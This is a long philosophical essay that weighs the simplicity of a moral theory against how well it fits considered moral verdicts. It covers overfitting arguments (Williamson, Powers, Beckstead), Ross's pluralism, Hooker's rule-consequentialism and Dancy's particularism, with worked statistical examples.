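As applied here, both formulas assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one case doesn't make a mistake about another more likely. But moral verdicts are often related. Suppose that the four verdicts that B matches and A misses all concern variations of one story and come from a single heuristic. They are then closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting them as one leaves 37 verdicts, of which A misses 3 and B misses 2. AIC now favours A, which scores 24.8 to B's 31.6.

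The formulas also assume that someone can count a theory's parameters. Suppose A's defender adds six exceptions, one for each verdict the theory misses. The amended theory matches all 40 verdicts and, by a simple count, has eight parameters. It scores 16.0 on AIC and 29.5 on BIC, better than either A or B, even though it is blatantly overfitted. The scores are misleading because the defender chose these six exceptions from a great many possible ones after seeing where they were needed, and the count of eight doesn't include that choice. Moral philosophers usually revise their principles in this way.

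Williamson accepts that philosophers can rarely count degrees of freedom, and uses the idea informally, as a warning against making the data too easy to fit. Argumenta's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a call for papers about his book, includes the question of whether formal models could make the idea precise. So in ethics, AIC and BIC can illustrate the argument but cannot yet be used to choose between real theories.

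### Powers on moral models

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, applies the argument to ethics and begins by distinguishing moral laws from moral models. A moral law is an exceptionless principle that helps to make acts right or wrong. A moral model only predicts which acts are right or wrong from a description of the circumstances. Like a scientific model, it can be useful even if it is simplified or partly false. For example, someone who believes that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences might use a principle about *foreseeable* consequences as a model, because nobody can know the actual ones beforehand. Powers assumes that there are moral facts for such models to predict.

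Powers uses Kant to illustrate an overfitted model. One version of the *categorical imperative*, Kant's basic principle, requires us to treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, and it makes no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant also held that a husband's superiority over his wife was compatible with their equality. Someone who started from Kant's principle and treated the common opinion of the time as data could make the two agree by adding a clause about the superiority of husbands. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

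Powers finds four faults in such a model. The clause is *ad hoc* because its only purpose is to match a verdict, and a match so easy to arrange is little evidence for the model. Because a flexible enough model can fit anything, it also suggests connections that do not exist, here between a wife's subordination and permissibility. Its predictions are poor, since a clause about male superiority would also justify unequal incomes and inequality in public life. Finally, the model cannot help anyone tell good data from bad, because it fits a prejudice as easily as a sound verdict.

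Most of Kant's contemporaries accepted inequality in public life, so the clause would have predicted their verdicts well even though it was wrong about morality. Suppose that the plain principle misses 6 of 40 accepted verdicts, and that four of these concern husbands and wives. If one extra parameter captures all four, AIC falls from 37.8 to 21.9 and BIC from 41.2 to 26.9, so both criteria favour the sexist version. Penalties for complexity help prevent a theory from fitting scattered errors, but they give little protection against a widespread prejudice that a single clause can express.

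Kant's plain principle could still have helped in another way, because its conflict with the verdict about marriage is a reason to reexamine that verdict. But the argument from overfitting doesn't guarantee that people will then give up the verdict. Kant's contemporaries might well have decided instead that the principle was too broad.

Powers thinks moral philosophers now run the same risk, because they routinely propose a principle, test it on a case and revise it if the result looks wrong. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under the trolley problem, many with variations. Work on self-defence and moral responsibility has produced similar collections of intricate cases. Each revision might be correct, but Powers knows of no accepted practice in ethics that guards against overfitting.

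Scientists guard against overfitting by setting aside some of their data, building the model on the rest and checking how well it predicts the part they held back. Powers sees no obvious way to do this in ethics, because it is unclear which verdicts to hold back and whether there are enough good ones to spare. Even with enough verdicts, a moral philosopher could only check a prediction against other verdicts, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast against the weather itself. A test on verdicts from eighteenth-century Prussia, for example, would have confirmed the clause about husbands.

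Despite these worries, Powers accepts simplicity only as a tie-breaker between models that are equal in every other relevant respect, and in ethics it is hard to know which respects are relevant. A more complex model might explain more or cover a wider range of cases. Powers also does not think that agreement among models will reveal overfitting, because the interesting cases are those on which even good models disagree.

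Powers proposes instead to restrict the cases that philosophers use to revise their models, because requiring the verdicts to be correct would only be advice to get better at ethics. A simple rule should generate the cases, and they should call for the same kind of moral evaluation. A rule about harming one person to save many generates the case of Edward, who can turn the trolley towards one person, and also a case in which someone can push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It does not so clearly generate Kamm's "Tractor Case", in which a tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley, if turned, will hit someone whose body stops the tractor. A model that gives an odd verdict about the tractor may therefore not need revision.

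This proposal would reduce the number of awkward verdicts that a theory must match, but it would not have excluded Kant's mistaken intuition about marriage. "A husband has authority over his wife" is a very simple rule for generating cases, and in his day it described ordinary marriages. The restriction screens out strange cases, but the most harmful mistakes may concern familiar ones. Powers also allows that moral laws, unlike models, must get every case right, including the tractor. Hooker and Ross both tried to say what makes acts wrong, which is closer to stating laws than to building models. A critic can therefore still test Hooker's principle with a demon who punishes the beneficiaries of promises.

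### Beckstead on how much to trust the verdicts

Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral thesis on the moral importance of the far future, draws on curve fitting to defend a different role for simplicity. He says the comparison with science is more than an analogy. On his view, moral intuitions are data, moral theories are hypotheses about what produced them, and hypotheses about bias describe the errors in them. He argues that people should compare the theories using Bayes' rule, starting from prior probabilities that reflect their background beliefs, their hunches and whatever weight they give to virtues such as simplicity.

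The more error people expect in their intuitions, the more they should rely on their priors. Suppose that someone starts out thinking a simple theory ten times as probable as a complex one, and that the complex theory matches four intuitive verdicts that the simple one misses. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, each multiplies the odds in favour of the complex theory by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Together the four multiply the odds by about 130,000, which makes the complex theory about 13,000 times as probable as the simple one. If each verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong, the four together multiply the odds by only about 5, and the simple theory remains about twice as probable.

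Beckstead illustrates shared errors with two compasses. One is often wrong but errs equally to either side, so averaging many readings reveals north. The other's readings vary around the wrong direction, so taking more of them does not help. Verdicts on variations of a single moral case may be like readings from the second compass. If the four verdicts above are either all right or all wrong, then at an error rate of 5% they multiply the odds by 19, rather than by the 130,000 they would if their errors were independent.

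Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples of one kind are weak evidence against a theory that does well on other cases. Suppose a method of judging cases is right 60% of the time and gives a verdict that conflicts with some theory. The theory may still be more than 40% likely to be true, because its success on other cases may make it likely that this verdict is mistaken.

But he accepts that a counterexample can defeat a theory if it reveals a consequence that the theory's supporters never intended, concerns a kind of case they had not considered, and relies on a firmly held verdict. One example is Derek Parfit's objection to *average utilitarianism*, the view that an outcome is better if average well-being is higher. Parfit compared a hell whose inhabitants suffer greatly with one that contains the same people and many more who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism implies that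 the second is better.

Beckstead argues that methods from the sciences can apply to moral philosophy even if it does not depend on observation, because the same reasoning works in mathematics. If people could not prove that every differentiable function is continuous but had a fallible test for each property, their confidence in the generalisation should depend on how probable it was beforehand and how often the tests give wrong results.

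Beckstead applies his method to a choice much like the one between Hooker and Ross. Someone undecided between rule-consequentialism and a pluralist theory might move towards rule-consequentialism after learning that intuitions are less reliable than they had thought. Beckstead presumes that the pluralist theory fits intuition better but has more adjustable parameters, whereas Hooker claims that the two fit equally well. If they do, trusting intuitions less changes little, because the intuitions did not favour either theory.

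Beckstead says that people should give more weight to their basic standards, "perhaps including simplicity", but he leaves the choice of standards open and does not argue that moral theories should be simple. A pluralist who already thinks that morality is probably messy could follow the same advice and become more confident in pluralism. Beckstead's argument makes simplicity matter more to people who already value it, whereas Williamson's offers a reason to start valuing it.

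### Objections to Williamson's method

The philosopher Daniel Greco, who reviewed Williamson's book, defends its general outlook. In *Biting Bullets*, he argues that if we want theories that explain our judgments instead of merely matching them, we must be willing to "bite the bullet", which means accepting a strange consequence for the sake of a simple theory. Leiter (2025), in *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, invited comments on Greco's review, and several readers objected to the method.

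Some of them saw a tension with Williamson's earlier work, in which he held that a person's evidence is what the person knows. Since nobody can know something false, false verdicts are not evidence. In the new book he speaks of "data", which can be false. Ross could use the older view to argue that if he knows that breaking a promise for one extra unit of good is wrong, that verdict cannot be a faulty measurement, and a true theory has to match it. Williamson can answer that people sometimes feel certain of things they do not know, but he would still have to say why Ross does not know this.

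Another reader distinguished occasional errors from robust patterns of judgment. Linguists set aside a speaker's occasional errors, but they expect a theory of a language to explain how competent speakers regularly use it, and Williamson sometimes treats such regular usage as mistaken. The reader was less sure that the objection applied to metaphysics. Whether it applies to ethics depends partly on whether moral truth is independent of what people judge. A realist can say that nearly everyone is mistaken about a kind of case, but this is harder to say if morality depends on shared practice, as grammar does.

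Harvey Lederman asked whether Williamson keeps his theory simple by making his psychology of error complicated. Williamson replies that psychologists need the heuristics anyway, to explain how people judge one another's beliefs in daily life. In ethics, utilitarians who say that people overrate promises because of a useful habit must answer the same objection. Their explanation does not count against their theory if psychologists have independent evidence of the habit, but if utilitarians invented the habit to protect their principle, it is as ad hoc as an exception written into the principle itself.

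Kit Fine suggested that a quantity fixed by the nature of things, such as the speed of light, is a constant and should not count as an adjustable parameter. Williamson answers that theorists can still adjust the value they assume for such a quantity as long as nobody knows its true value. A defender of Ross might likewise say that the true weight of fidelity against beneficence is fixed, but since nobody knows that weight, the defender can still adjust the assumed weight to suit each verdict.

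One of Leiter's readers pointed out that people need not choose between a simple theory with a consequence they think false and a complicated theory they distrust. The reader imagined a geometer who knows only Euclid's system and doubts one of its axioms. She can reasonably withhold belief from that system before she has worked out an alternative. Likewise, someone who thinks that Hooker's principle gives wrong answers in certain cases, and that Ross's list is too flexible to be tested by cases, could believe neither theory and still be confident that promises matter.

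## Why pluralists and particularists put fit before simplicity

Ross thought that anyone who reflects on promises will be more certain that they matter than of any theory on which they don't matter. He was one of the British *intuitionists*, who held that people can know basic moral truths without deriving them from anything else. If they were right, a theory that contradicts something people already know is false, however simple it is. Particularists, who became prominent in the 1980s, distrust simple theories because they doubt that right acts have enough in common for any set of principles to capture them.

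### Moore and Ross on the price of unity

Moore stated the intuitionists' attitude bluntly in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its last chapter he argued that many things are good in themselves, the greatest being personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He found little symmetry among values, since he thought that pain by itself is a great evil but pleasure by itself is not a great good. He also held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. *Moore in the Middle* (Hurka 2003) illustrates this with two states that are worth 5 units each on their own and 15 together, because combining them adds 5 units that belong to neither part.

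Moore expected readers to complain that such a theory lacked system. He replied that nobody is entitled to assume that the truth on any subject will be symmetrical, and that philosophers should not seek unity "at the expense of truth". He accepted that ethical truths might turn out to be unified, but thought that anyone who claimed they were needed evidence from ethics itself. Sober later argued similarly that reasons for preferring simple hypotheses must come from the subject in question.

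Moore was a pluralist about goods, but in 1903 he gave all right acts a single ground by defining the right act as the one that produces the most good. Ross thought this inconsistent. He argued that there is no more reason to expect one ground for all right acts than to expect one ground for all good things, and he supposed that nobody who considered the matter would expect the latter. Moore could have answered that his definition settled the question, but Hurka notes that Moore later gave up the definition and treated the link between rightness and goodness as a substantive claim. Ross's argument has no force against hedonists, who think pleasure alone makes all good things good.

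Ross's best-known remark on the subject comes from *The Right and the Good*, where he ranked loyalty to the facts above "a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity". An architectonic is a systematic structure. Admirers still quote the sentence, including _db, who uses it to introduce a defence of Ross's ethics on the online Philosophy Forum. The word "hastily" matters because Ross did look for ways to shorten his list of duties, and found some. He objected to theories that achieve simplicity by leaving something out.

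### What Ross thought people know

Ross wanted to be loyal to the facts, and in ethics he took these to be the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people. A physicist can ignore what educated people believe about motion and go back to observation. Ross thought ethics has no observations to go back to, because we can learn what is right and wrong only by thinking about it. Some convictions are illusory, but he held that the only reason to reject one is that it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. A theory's simplicity is not a conviction about what is right, so on this view it cannot by itself be a reason to reject one.

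A simple *principle* can still be chosen under these rules if people find it evident on reflection. Ross reported that he had genuinely tried to believe that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, but could not shake off the belief that promises are binding.

Ross was confident only about the general principles of duty, a limit his critics sometimes overlook. He compared judging what to do all things considered to judging how beautiful a poem is, so by his own standard his verdict about the 1,001 units of good is only a probable opinion. That seems a weak basis for rejecting a theory, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that it is not self-evident that one should break the promise for one extra unit of good. If it were self-evident that the right act always produces the most good, this would be self-evident too.

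Utilitarians usually try to restore the fit by saying that breaking a promise weakens trust and keeping it strengthens trust, so the two acts never differ by just one unit. Ross let the gain in trust be x and the loss y, so that keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x units of good and breaking it produces 1,001 − y. He then raised the immediate benefit of breaking it to 1,000 + x + y + z. Subtracting the loss of trust leaves 1,000 + x + z, which is more than keeping the promise produces, however small z is. If x is 30 and y is 20, for example, a benefit of 1,051 means the utilitarian must again recommend breaking a promise for one more unit of good. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody will ever learn whether he kept it, so general trust is not at stake, but Ross thought the duty remained.

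By Beckstead's method, high confidence of this kind can outweigh a large advantage in simplicity, even the earlier 3,876 to 1 in favour of a particular one-principle theory. Suppose that the simple theory denies three of Ross's basic duties, and that each of the three convictions has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the convictions multiply the odds in favour of the pluralist theory by 99³, or about 970,000, making it about 250 times as probable as its rival. With a 10% chance of error, they multiply the odds by only 729, and the simple theory stays ahead by about 5 to 1. Ross claimed to *know* that the duties hold, so on his view simplicity would matter even less than in the first calculation.

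However, the errors may share a source, like the readings of Beckstead's second compass. If one upbringing produced all three convictions, they may multiply the odds by only 99 at an error rate of 1%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross himself suggested that some of people's strongest moral revulsions might be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes, though he thought most errors concerned middle-level rules rather than the basic duties. The entry also notes that Ross criticised rival theories for conflicting with what the "plain man" thinks, although the convictions he set out to respect were those of thoughtful and well-educated people. The more he allows reflection to correct ordinary opinion, the weaker his objection that rival theories contradict it.

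None of this gives Ross an advantage over Hooker, whose theory includes the same duties. To use his convictions against Hooker, Ross would have to know why promises bind, not only that they do. He believed he did, and said that our certainty depends on the act fulfilling a promise, not on its consequences. Hooker can accept that people need no theory to know that promises bind, and still think a theory explains why they do. The philosopher Robert Audi, who is sympathetic to intuitionism, points out that a moral claim can be evident on reflection and also follow from something deeper.

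### The charge that Ross's duties are a heap

Critics of pluralism complain that Ross offers an unconnected heap of duties. McNaughton separates two charges. The first is that nothing explains why some duties are on the list and others are not, so people who disagree about the list can only appeal to their intuitions. The second is that Ross does not rank the duties, so he gives no guidance when they conflict.

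In answer to the first, McNaughton argues in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that Ross's theory has two levels, with a few basic duties that explain many derived ones. People can therefore argue about which duties belong on the basic list. Paying debts does not, because anyone with a debt has at least implicitly promised to repay it, so paying it is a case of keeping a promise. Honouring one's parents may not belong there either. If that duty comes from gratitude, a child whose parents gave it nothing would not have it, whereas a basic duty to honour one's parents would apply to every child. A critic can also argue for adding a duty that nothing on the list explains.

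McNaughton adds that nobody calls Euclid's geometry unsystematic because it has five basic axioms. The history of the fifth axiom, about parallel lines, supports his comparison, though he doesn't mention it. For about two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive that axiom from the other four, evidently because they thought four would be better than five. Euclid's system was no worse when they discovered that this was impossible. The history is less helpful to Ross, who compared the certainty of the basic duties to that of the axioms of geometry. The fifth axiom does not hold of physical space as Einstein's general theory of relativity describes it. Ross would have been safer comparing the duties only to arithmetic, since the fifth axiom shows that a principle can seem evident to careful people for centuries and still not be true of the world.

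McNaughton looks for some further unity among the duties and finds little. Ross sorted them partly by what they rest on, such as one's own past acts or the past acts of others. But this scheme has no place for the duty not to injure people, and it cannot explain why kindness from others creates a duty of gratitude but injury from them creates no duty of revenge. The duties do not all rest on personal relationships either, since we owe beneficence to strangers. One could also try to derive the duties from a common theoretical basis, as Kant tried to do by putting every proposed rule of conduct to the same test. McNaughton leaves open whether the duties would still be distinct if this succeeded.

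Berys Gaut took up a version of this idea in *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism* (1999), a direct reply to Hooker. He argues that a general procedure of rational justification can tie the duties together and help settle disputes about them, without any further moral principle. Reflective equilibrium could be such a procedure. But a procedure for deciding which principles to accept does not explain what makes acts right, and Hooker's complaint was that Ross leaves this unexplained. Two people could use the same procedure, one arriving at seven basic duties and the other at one.

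Gaut also argues that the unity Hooker offers has a drawback. In the 1996 version of Hooker's theory, which code is best depends on what the next generation is like. If our children were going to be very stupid, the best code would have to be simple enough for them to learn. If they were going to be wicked, it might forbid only the worst crimes, since a stricter code would be too hard to enforce. Gaut asks why our duties should depend on our children's dispositions. He concedes that Hooker could adjust the details, and Hooker's later formulation does refer to each new generation, but each adjustment makes the single principle longer. Gaut adds that a pluralist can treat whatever is sound in a rival theory as one consideration among several. This makes pluralism easier to fit to our convictions, but an opponent worried about overfitting will see that as a fault.

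The second charge was that Ross gives no guidance about conflicts. McNaughton replies that even without fixed weights, the theory has some definite implications. If two acts would produce about equal amounts of good and only one of them keeps a promise, that act is right. Breaking the promise is right only if it would do considerably more good. McNaughton also considers a stronger view, on which some duties can never be outweighed beyond a certain point, so that no benefit would justify killing an innocent child. Cases can therefore test Ross's theory at some points. For example, someone who thought it permissible to break a promise when nothing was to be gained would have to reject the theory or change their mind. But between these extremes, Ross can accept almost any verdict.

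### One feature doing several jobs

Pluralists have also questioned whether a theory with one principle is simpler overall. Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, grants that a single basic principle makes a theory simpler and, other things being equal, better. He argues that other things are not equal, because a moral theory has to account for four kinds of reason:

1. the reason why a person ought to do an act;
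2. the reason the person has to do it;
3. the reason for which a good person does it;
4. the reason the victim has to resent its not being done.

On Ross's theory, one feature plays four roles. If I promised to help you, that fact explains why I ought to help, gives me a reason to help, moves me to help if I am decent, and gives you a reason to resent it if I stay at home.

Stratton-Lake tests a form of utilitarianism on H. A. Prichard's case of a landslide that wrecks a village and injures everyone but one man. The man can find food and shelter for only one person. Most people think he should help his father before a stranger, although both would benefit equally. A utilitarian can agree by counting a son's helping his father as good in itself, which increases the total good. But then the son's reason for helping is that it makes the world better. Stratton-Lake doubts that a good son would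 help for that reason. He also thinks it cannot explain at all why the father would resent his son for helping the stranger, because anyone may disapprove of someone who leaves the world worse than it could have been, but only the father has been wronged.

This argument was aimed at utilitarians. Hooker's theory already includes the motive and the resentment, because people who internalise a rule about promises want to keep them and resent those who don't. But Hooker must accept that the good person's reason for keeping a promise differs from the ultimate reason why it ought to be kept. Stratton-Lake thinks any theory that separates the two is implausible and loses some of the simplicity it gained by having one principle. The stronger objection is that Hooker's theory does not fit what people think about why promises matter. It is hard to show that the theory is more complicated, because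 his principle yields all four reasons, even if by a longer route.

The objection also counts against some of Ross's own simplifications. Ross derives the duty not to lie partly from an implicit promise to speak truthfully. But people usually resent a lie because it was a lie, and few have an implicit promise in mind. If a theory's basic reasons must be the ones that move decent people and explain why victims are angry, Ross may have to lengthen his list of basic duties to include honesty.

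Pluralists count regret among the things a moral theory should fit. Someone who breaks a promise to help at an accident may be right to do so and still reasonably feel that something was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker's argument that this feeling is puzzling if only one thing matters, since the person chose more of it over less. If promises and welfare matter separately, breaking the promise is still a loss even when helping matters more. This is a reason to prefer Ross to a utilitarian who agrees with him about what to do. It is a weaker reason to prefer him to Hooker, who can say that people with the best moral training would feel regret even when they were right to break a promise.

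### Why people want one principle

Some pluralists try to explain why monism attracts people. Hurka reports that Moore thought it obvious that several kinds of thing are good, and that he attributed monism's popularity to philosophers mistakenly assuming that goodness must be identical with a single natural property, and then looking for that property.

Susan Wolf's defence of pluralism suggests a different reason why people want a single moral principle. According to Heathwood's summary in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015), Wolf argued in 1992 that one kind of pluralism allows for a moderate relativism that does not collapse into a troubling subjectivism. People who overlook this middle position may think they must choose between a principle that settles every moral question and the view that any answer is as good as another, and so badly want the principle whether or not there is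 evidence for it. If some moral questions have no single correct answer but many others do, the need for one principle is much less urgent.

A diagnosis like this can weaken the case for monism, but only to the extent that the case relied on the wish. If a hiker believes a bridge is safe because she is desperate to get home, her belief is no evidence about the bridge, since she would believe it whether or not the bridge was safe. But her desperation does not make an engineer's inspection report any less reliable. Similarly, someone whose only argument is that a unified theory is more satisfying should worry about where the satisfaction comes from. Zhao's argument about coincidence and Williamson's about overfitting do not depend on anyone's wishes, so the diagnosis does not weaken them.

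Monists can also use this style of argument against pluralists, as utilitarians do when they explain the sense that promises bind us as a useful habit. To discredit either side this way, a critic has to show that people would hold its view whether or not it was true, and that they have no other good reason to hold it.

### Reasons that change sides

Ross's pluralism relies on claims about features of acts, such as the claim that keeping a promise counts in an act's favour whatever else is true of the act. He compared this to the way an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area or the size of its third angle. He thought people discover that promises matter in much the same way as children discover that two and two make four. A child sees it with matches, then with balls, and finally grasps that it must always be so. An adult sees that one promise matters, then another, and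 then that any promise does.

Jonathan Dancy, whose *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) is the fullest defence of particularism, holds that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another and a reason against it in a third. This view is the *holism of reasons*. Dancy points out that reasons for belief also work this way. If a ball looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue.

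A moral case can work in the same way. Suppose a teacher could read out a pupil's clumsy poem so that the class can laugh at it. The pupil's humiliation counts 50 units against the act, and each classmate who laughs gets one unit of pleasure. If pleasure always counts in favour of an act, twenty laughing classmates reduce the balance against it to 30, and sixty make the balance 10 units in favour. Most people would say that a larger laughing audience makes the act worse. On their view, each classmate's pleasure counts against the act, so with sixty laughing the balance against it is 110. If the teacher read out a good joke instead, each classmate's pleasure would count in favour.

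A pluralist can reply by describing the reason more carefully. Heathwood notes that Ross counted only deserved and innocent pleasures as good, and laughter at someone's humiliation is not innocent. A pluralist can give the same reply to one of Dancy's examples, in which a person borrows a book and then learns that the lender had stolen it from a library. Dancy thinks that having borrowed the book from this lender is now no reason at all to return it to him. A defender of principles would say that the reason was always that one had borrowed the book *from someone entitled to lend it*.

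Dancy objects to such repairs. A promise made under threat may give no reason to keep it, but the absence of a threat is not part of the reason for keeping an ordinary promise. A woman who has come to the station to meet a friend will explain that she promised to, and it would be odd for her to add that nobody forced her to promise. Dancy calls background conditions like the absence of a threat *enablers*. He thinks a principle that lists them all confuses the reason with the circumstances that let it operate, and he sees no ground for confidence that the list would ever be complete.

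Ross's theory already allows for some of this. He treats the duty not to lie as derived, so a lie may be wrong in one setting and unobjectionable in another, as in the card game Cheat. Ross is a holist about derived duties and denies holism only about basic ones. He and Dancy therefore disagree about whether the exceptions stop at some level.

If Dancy is right, even a theory that fits accepted verdicts very well is a poor guide to new cases. It may match forty verdicts about promises and fail on the forty-first, because some circumstance absent from the others makes that promise count for nothing. The argument from overfitting depends on the assumption that old and new data come from the same source, so that a curve drawn through the old points can be roughly right about the new ones. A thoroughgoing holist has no reason to assume this about morality, and so no reason to expect simple theories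 to predict better than complicated ones.

### Whether right acts share a pattern

Particularists often support this with a claim about moral concepts that Dancy takes from John McDowell. A cruel act may be a blow, a joke, a silence or an expensive present. According to McDowell, someone who could describe these acts only in neutral terms, with no grasp of what makes cruelty bad, could not see what they have in common or tell whether a new act was cruel. Philosophers call this the *shapelessness* of moral concepts.

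Most of the early intuitionists would have partly resisted McDowell's view of concepts such as courage. *Common Themes* (2014), a study of their school, which included Sidgwick and Ross, contrasts them with present-day philosophers who think such concepts cannot be analysed in terms of more general ones. Sidgwick said that such concepts contain a hidden reference to the good. Without it, he thought, nobody could explain the difference between courage and foolhardiness, or between generosity and extravagance. The early intuitionists therefore had few basic moral *concepts*, even when, like Ross, they had several basic principles. But Sidgwick's analysis still uses the moral term "good", so it does not supply the neutral description of courageous acts that McDowell thinks impossible.

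In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to particularists with an argument about how people learn the word "right". People learn it from a limited number of examples, then apply it to acts they have never come across, and others usually understand them. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in neutral terms, the examples would be no help with new cases, and nobody could learn the word. Since people do learn it, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that right acts must share a pattern.

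The three also stress that two acts cannot differ in rightness unless they differ in some other way, which almost all moral philosophers accept. It follows that one could in principle describe every possible right act in neutral terms, even if the description were endlessly long. The question is whether that description would be a mere list or have some unity that a learner could pick up.

Dancy accepts that right acts have something in common, but he denies that it must be visible in a morally neutral description of them. All right acts are alike in being the acts that the reasons favour, and a person needs moral understanding to recognise this likeness. A learner acquires the ability to see which considerations matter in a situation and how they bear on one another. The difficulty is that learners start without moral understanding. A child hears words and sees people hit one another or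 share their food, and has to get from these to the idea of a reason. If the neutral facts formed no pattern at all, it would be mysterious how so many children come to hold roughly the same moral views.

Dancy can admit that what people respond to has some pattern but insist that the pattern is too complicated to state. Similarly, children learn from examples to recognise grammatical sentences, so those sentences must have something in common, but linguists have not written down all the rules of any language. The argument from learning therefore supports the claim that there is a pattern, but not that the pattern is simple. At most, it implies that people can learn moral concepts from the examples they meet, and they might be able to learn a long list of duties with many exceptions this way.

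Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge gave a different defence of principles in *Principled Ethics* (2006), where they argue that principles are compatible with holism. Someone could hold that an act's giving pleasure counts in its favour unless the pleasure is taken in another person's suffering, in which case it counts against the act. This is a principle, yet it lets the same feature count for some acts and against others. The story about the poem therefore cannot show by itself that morality lacks principles.

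Dancy replied that if reasons are holistic, it would be an extraordinary accident if a set of principles captured them completely. McKeever and Ridge think that moral knowledge gives us grounds to expect such principles. A person who knows that a promise gives her a reason today must have some grasp of what would have cancelled that reason, such as a threat or a fraud. If the possible cancelling conditions were endless and unrelated, she could never be confident that none was present. Yet people with good judgment are often justifiably confident. McKeever and Ridge infer that the conditions are few enough for a person to master, and that philosophers should try to write them down.

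Dancy's defenders can say that we can be confident in a moral judgment without a complete list of what could defeat it, just as a driver can know that a road is clear without being able to list everything that might block it. McKeever and Ridge would have to show that moral knowledge requires more than this. Even then, they would only have given a reason to look for a finite set of principles, and Ross's five duties with their exceptions would be such a set as much as Hooker's one principle.

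### What would make simplicity count

A utilitarian who wants simplicity to outweigh Ross's three convictions has to show that they are unreliable enough. On the earlier figures, and if errors are independent, each conviction would need more than about a 6% chance of being wrong for the simpler theory to come out ahead. Experiments on how people judge cases are relevant, but they mostly concern verdicts on particular acts, about which Ross himself claimed no certainty. The utilitarian's task is easier if the convictions share a source, so the pluralist has reason to show that they do not, for example by finding them in societies that bring up children very differently.

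Without doubting the duty to keep promises, Hooker can ask whether something further explains it. He needs only for that question to be open, and the argument from self-evidence does not settle it. Some pluralists will object that a principle that merely reproduces their duties is idle. But to exclude it on grounds of fit, they must claim to know that the promise *alone* explains the duty. Their best support for this claim is Stratton-Lake's appeal to resentment, which is less secure than the conviction that promises bind.

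Particularists need to show more than that moral principles have exceptions, since a principle can include its exceptions. They have to make it plausible that new circumstances will keep changing the force of familiar reasons without limit. Their opponents have to show that the pattern people learn is short enough to write down, which doesn't follow from the fact that people learn it. Particularists also have to explain why moral experience helps. Most of them think that someone who has dealt with many hard cases judges the next one better than a beginner does. If so, something carries over from old cases to new ones, and it is fair to ask whether a theory could describe it and how long the description would have to be.

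## The case that simplicity is only a practical advantage

Alan Thomas, one of the pluralists who replied to Hooker in 2000, argued that if Hooker's principle gives the same verdicts as Ross's list of duties, it is an idle wheel, a part that could be removed from a machine without changing what the machine does. Anyone who already accepts the duties to keep promises, avoid injury and so on can judge cases without the principle.

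Thomas's objection depends on the premise that no theory can be better than another that fits the verdicts equally well. Hooker rejects this premise in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020). He calls parsimony "a decisive consideration" between theories that match our convictions about equally well, because each extra postulate is one more thing a theory assumes and does not explain. This will not persuade someone who agrees with Thomas, since it takes for granted that something besides fit matters. Brand-Ballard argues instead that pluralists themselves reject the premise when they argue with particularists, and that one principle is sometimes more useful than several.

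### What pluralists say against particularists

A particularist with excellent judgment could agree with Ross about every case but deny that promises always matter. If no theory can be better than another that fits the verdicts equally well, Ross's list is no better than her case-by-case judgment, and his seven principles are superfluous too. Pluralists reject this conclusion. As *generalists*, they think that sound moral judgment depends on principles and that principles have advantages over judging without them. Brand-Ballard concludes that pluralists are in an awkward position if they dismiss Hooker for claiming the same sort of advantage over them.

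A pluralist could reply that particularism fits our convictions less well than Ross's theory does. Most people believe that promises matter in general, not just that particular promises do, and the particularist has to deny the general belief. This reply keeps the premise but widens fit to include general beliefs. Hooker can then appeal to another general belief that many people share, that morality is at bottom impartial and everyone counts equally. His theory fits that belief better than Ross's does, so the two theories no longer tie.

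Brand-Ballard's first answer works only against pluralists. A particularist can accept the premise and say that Hooker's principle and Ross's list are both idle. The answer also shows only that pluralists must allow some advantage besides fit. They could still deny that having one principle instead of seven is such an advantage.

### Felix, Oscar and their biological parents

Brand-Ballard's second answer is that a single principle can save effort. He thinks critics overlook this because the saving rarely shows in ordinary decisions. It shows in what he calls *second-order* deliberation, when people work out whether the basic duties support some further, derived duty. In his example, the disputed duty is a duty to biological parents.

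Suppose a couple gave up their child for adoption at birth and now, old and poor, ask the grown child for help. A pluralist has to consider several basic duties in turn. The child never promised the couple anything and never wronged them, so fidelity and reparation do not apply. Beneficence gives the child a reason to help them, but no stronger a reason than to help any other old people in need. Whether gratitude applies depends on whether giving someone life counts as a service. If two pluralists disagree about that, Ross's theory offers them little beyond further reflection. A follower of Hooker has to ask only whether a code that includes a duty to help such parents would have greater expected value than a code without it.

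Answering that one question could still take a lot of work. It depends on how many parents would receive care, how heavily the duty would weigh on adopted people, and whether it would affect parents' willingness to give up children they cannot raise. Evidence could bear on all of these, which is an advantage over a dispute about what deserves gratitude. But the evidence may not be enough, and Hooker then advises keeping to conventional morality, which may be divided about biological parents. Brand-Ballard says his claim about efficiency is untested. A proper test would have to measure both how quickly people using each theory reached an answer and how often they reached the same one.

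Even if the test favoured Hooker, the result would not show that his theory is correct. Where the two theories agree about a derived duty, his principle would be like a table of logarithms. Such tables saved people hours of work when they multiplied large numbers, but nobody thought the tables revealed what multiplication was. Where the theories disagree, the quick answer may be wrong.

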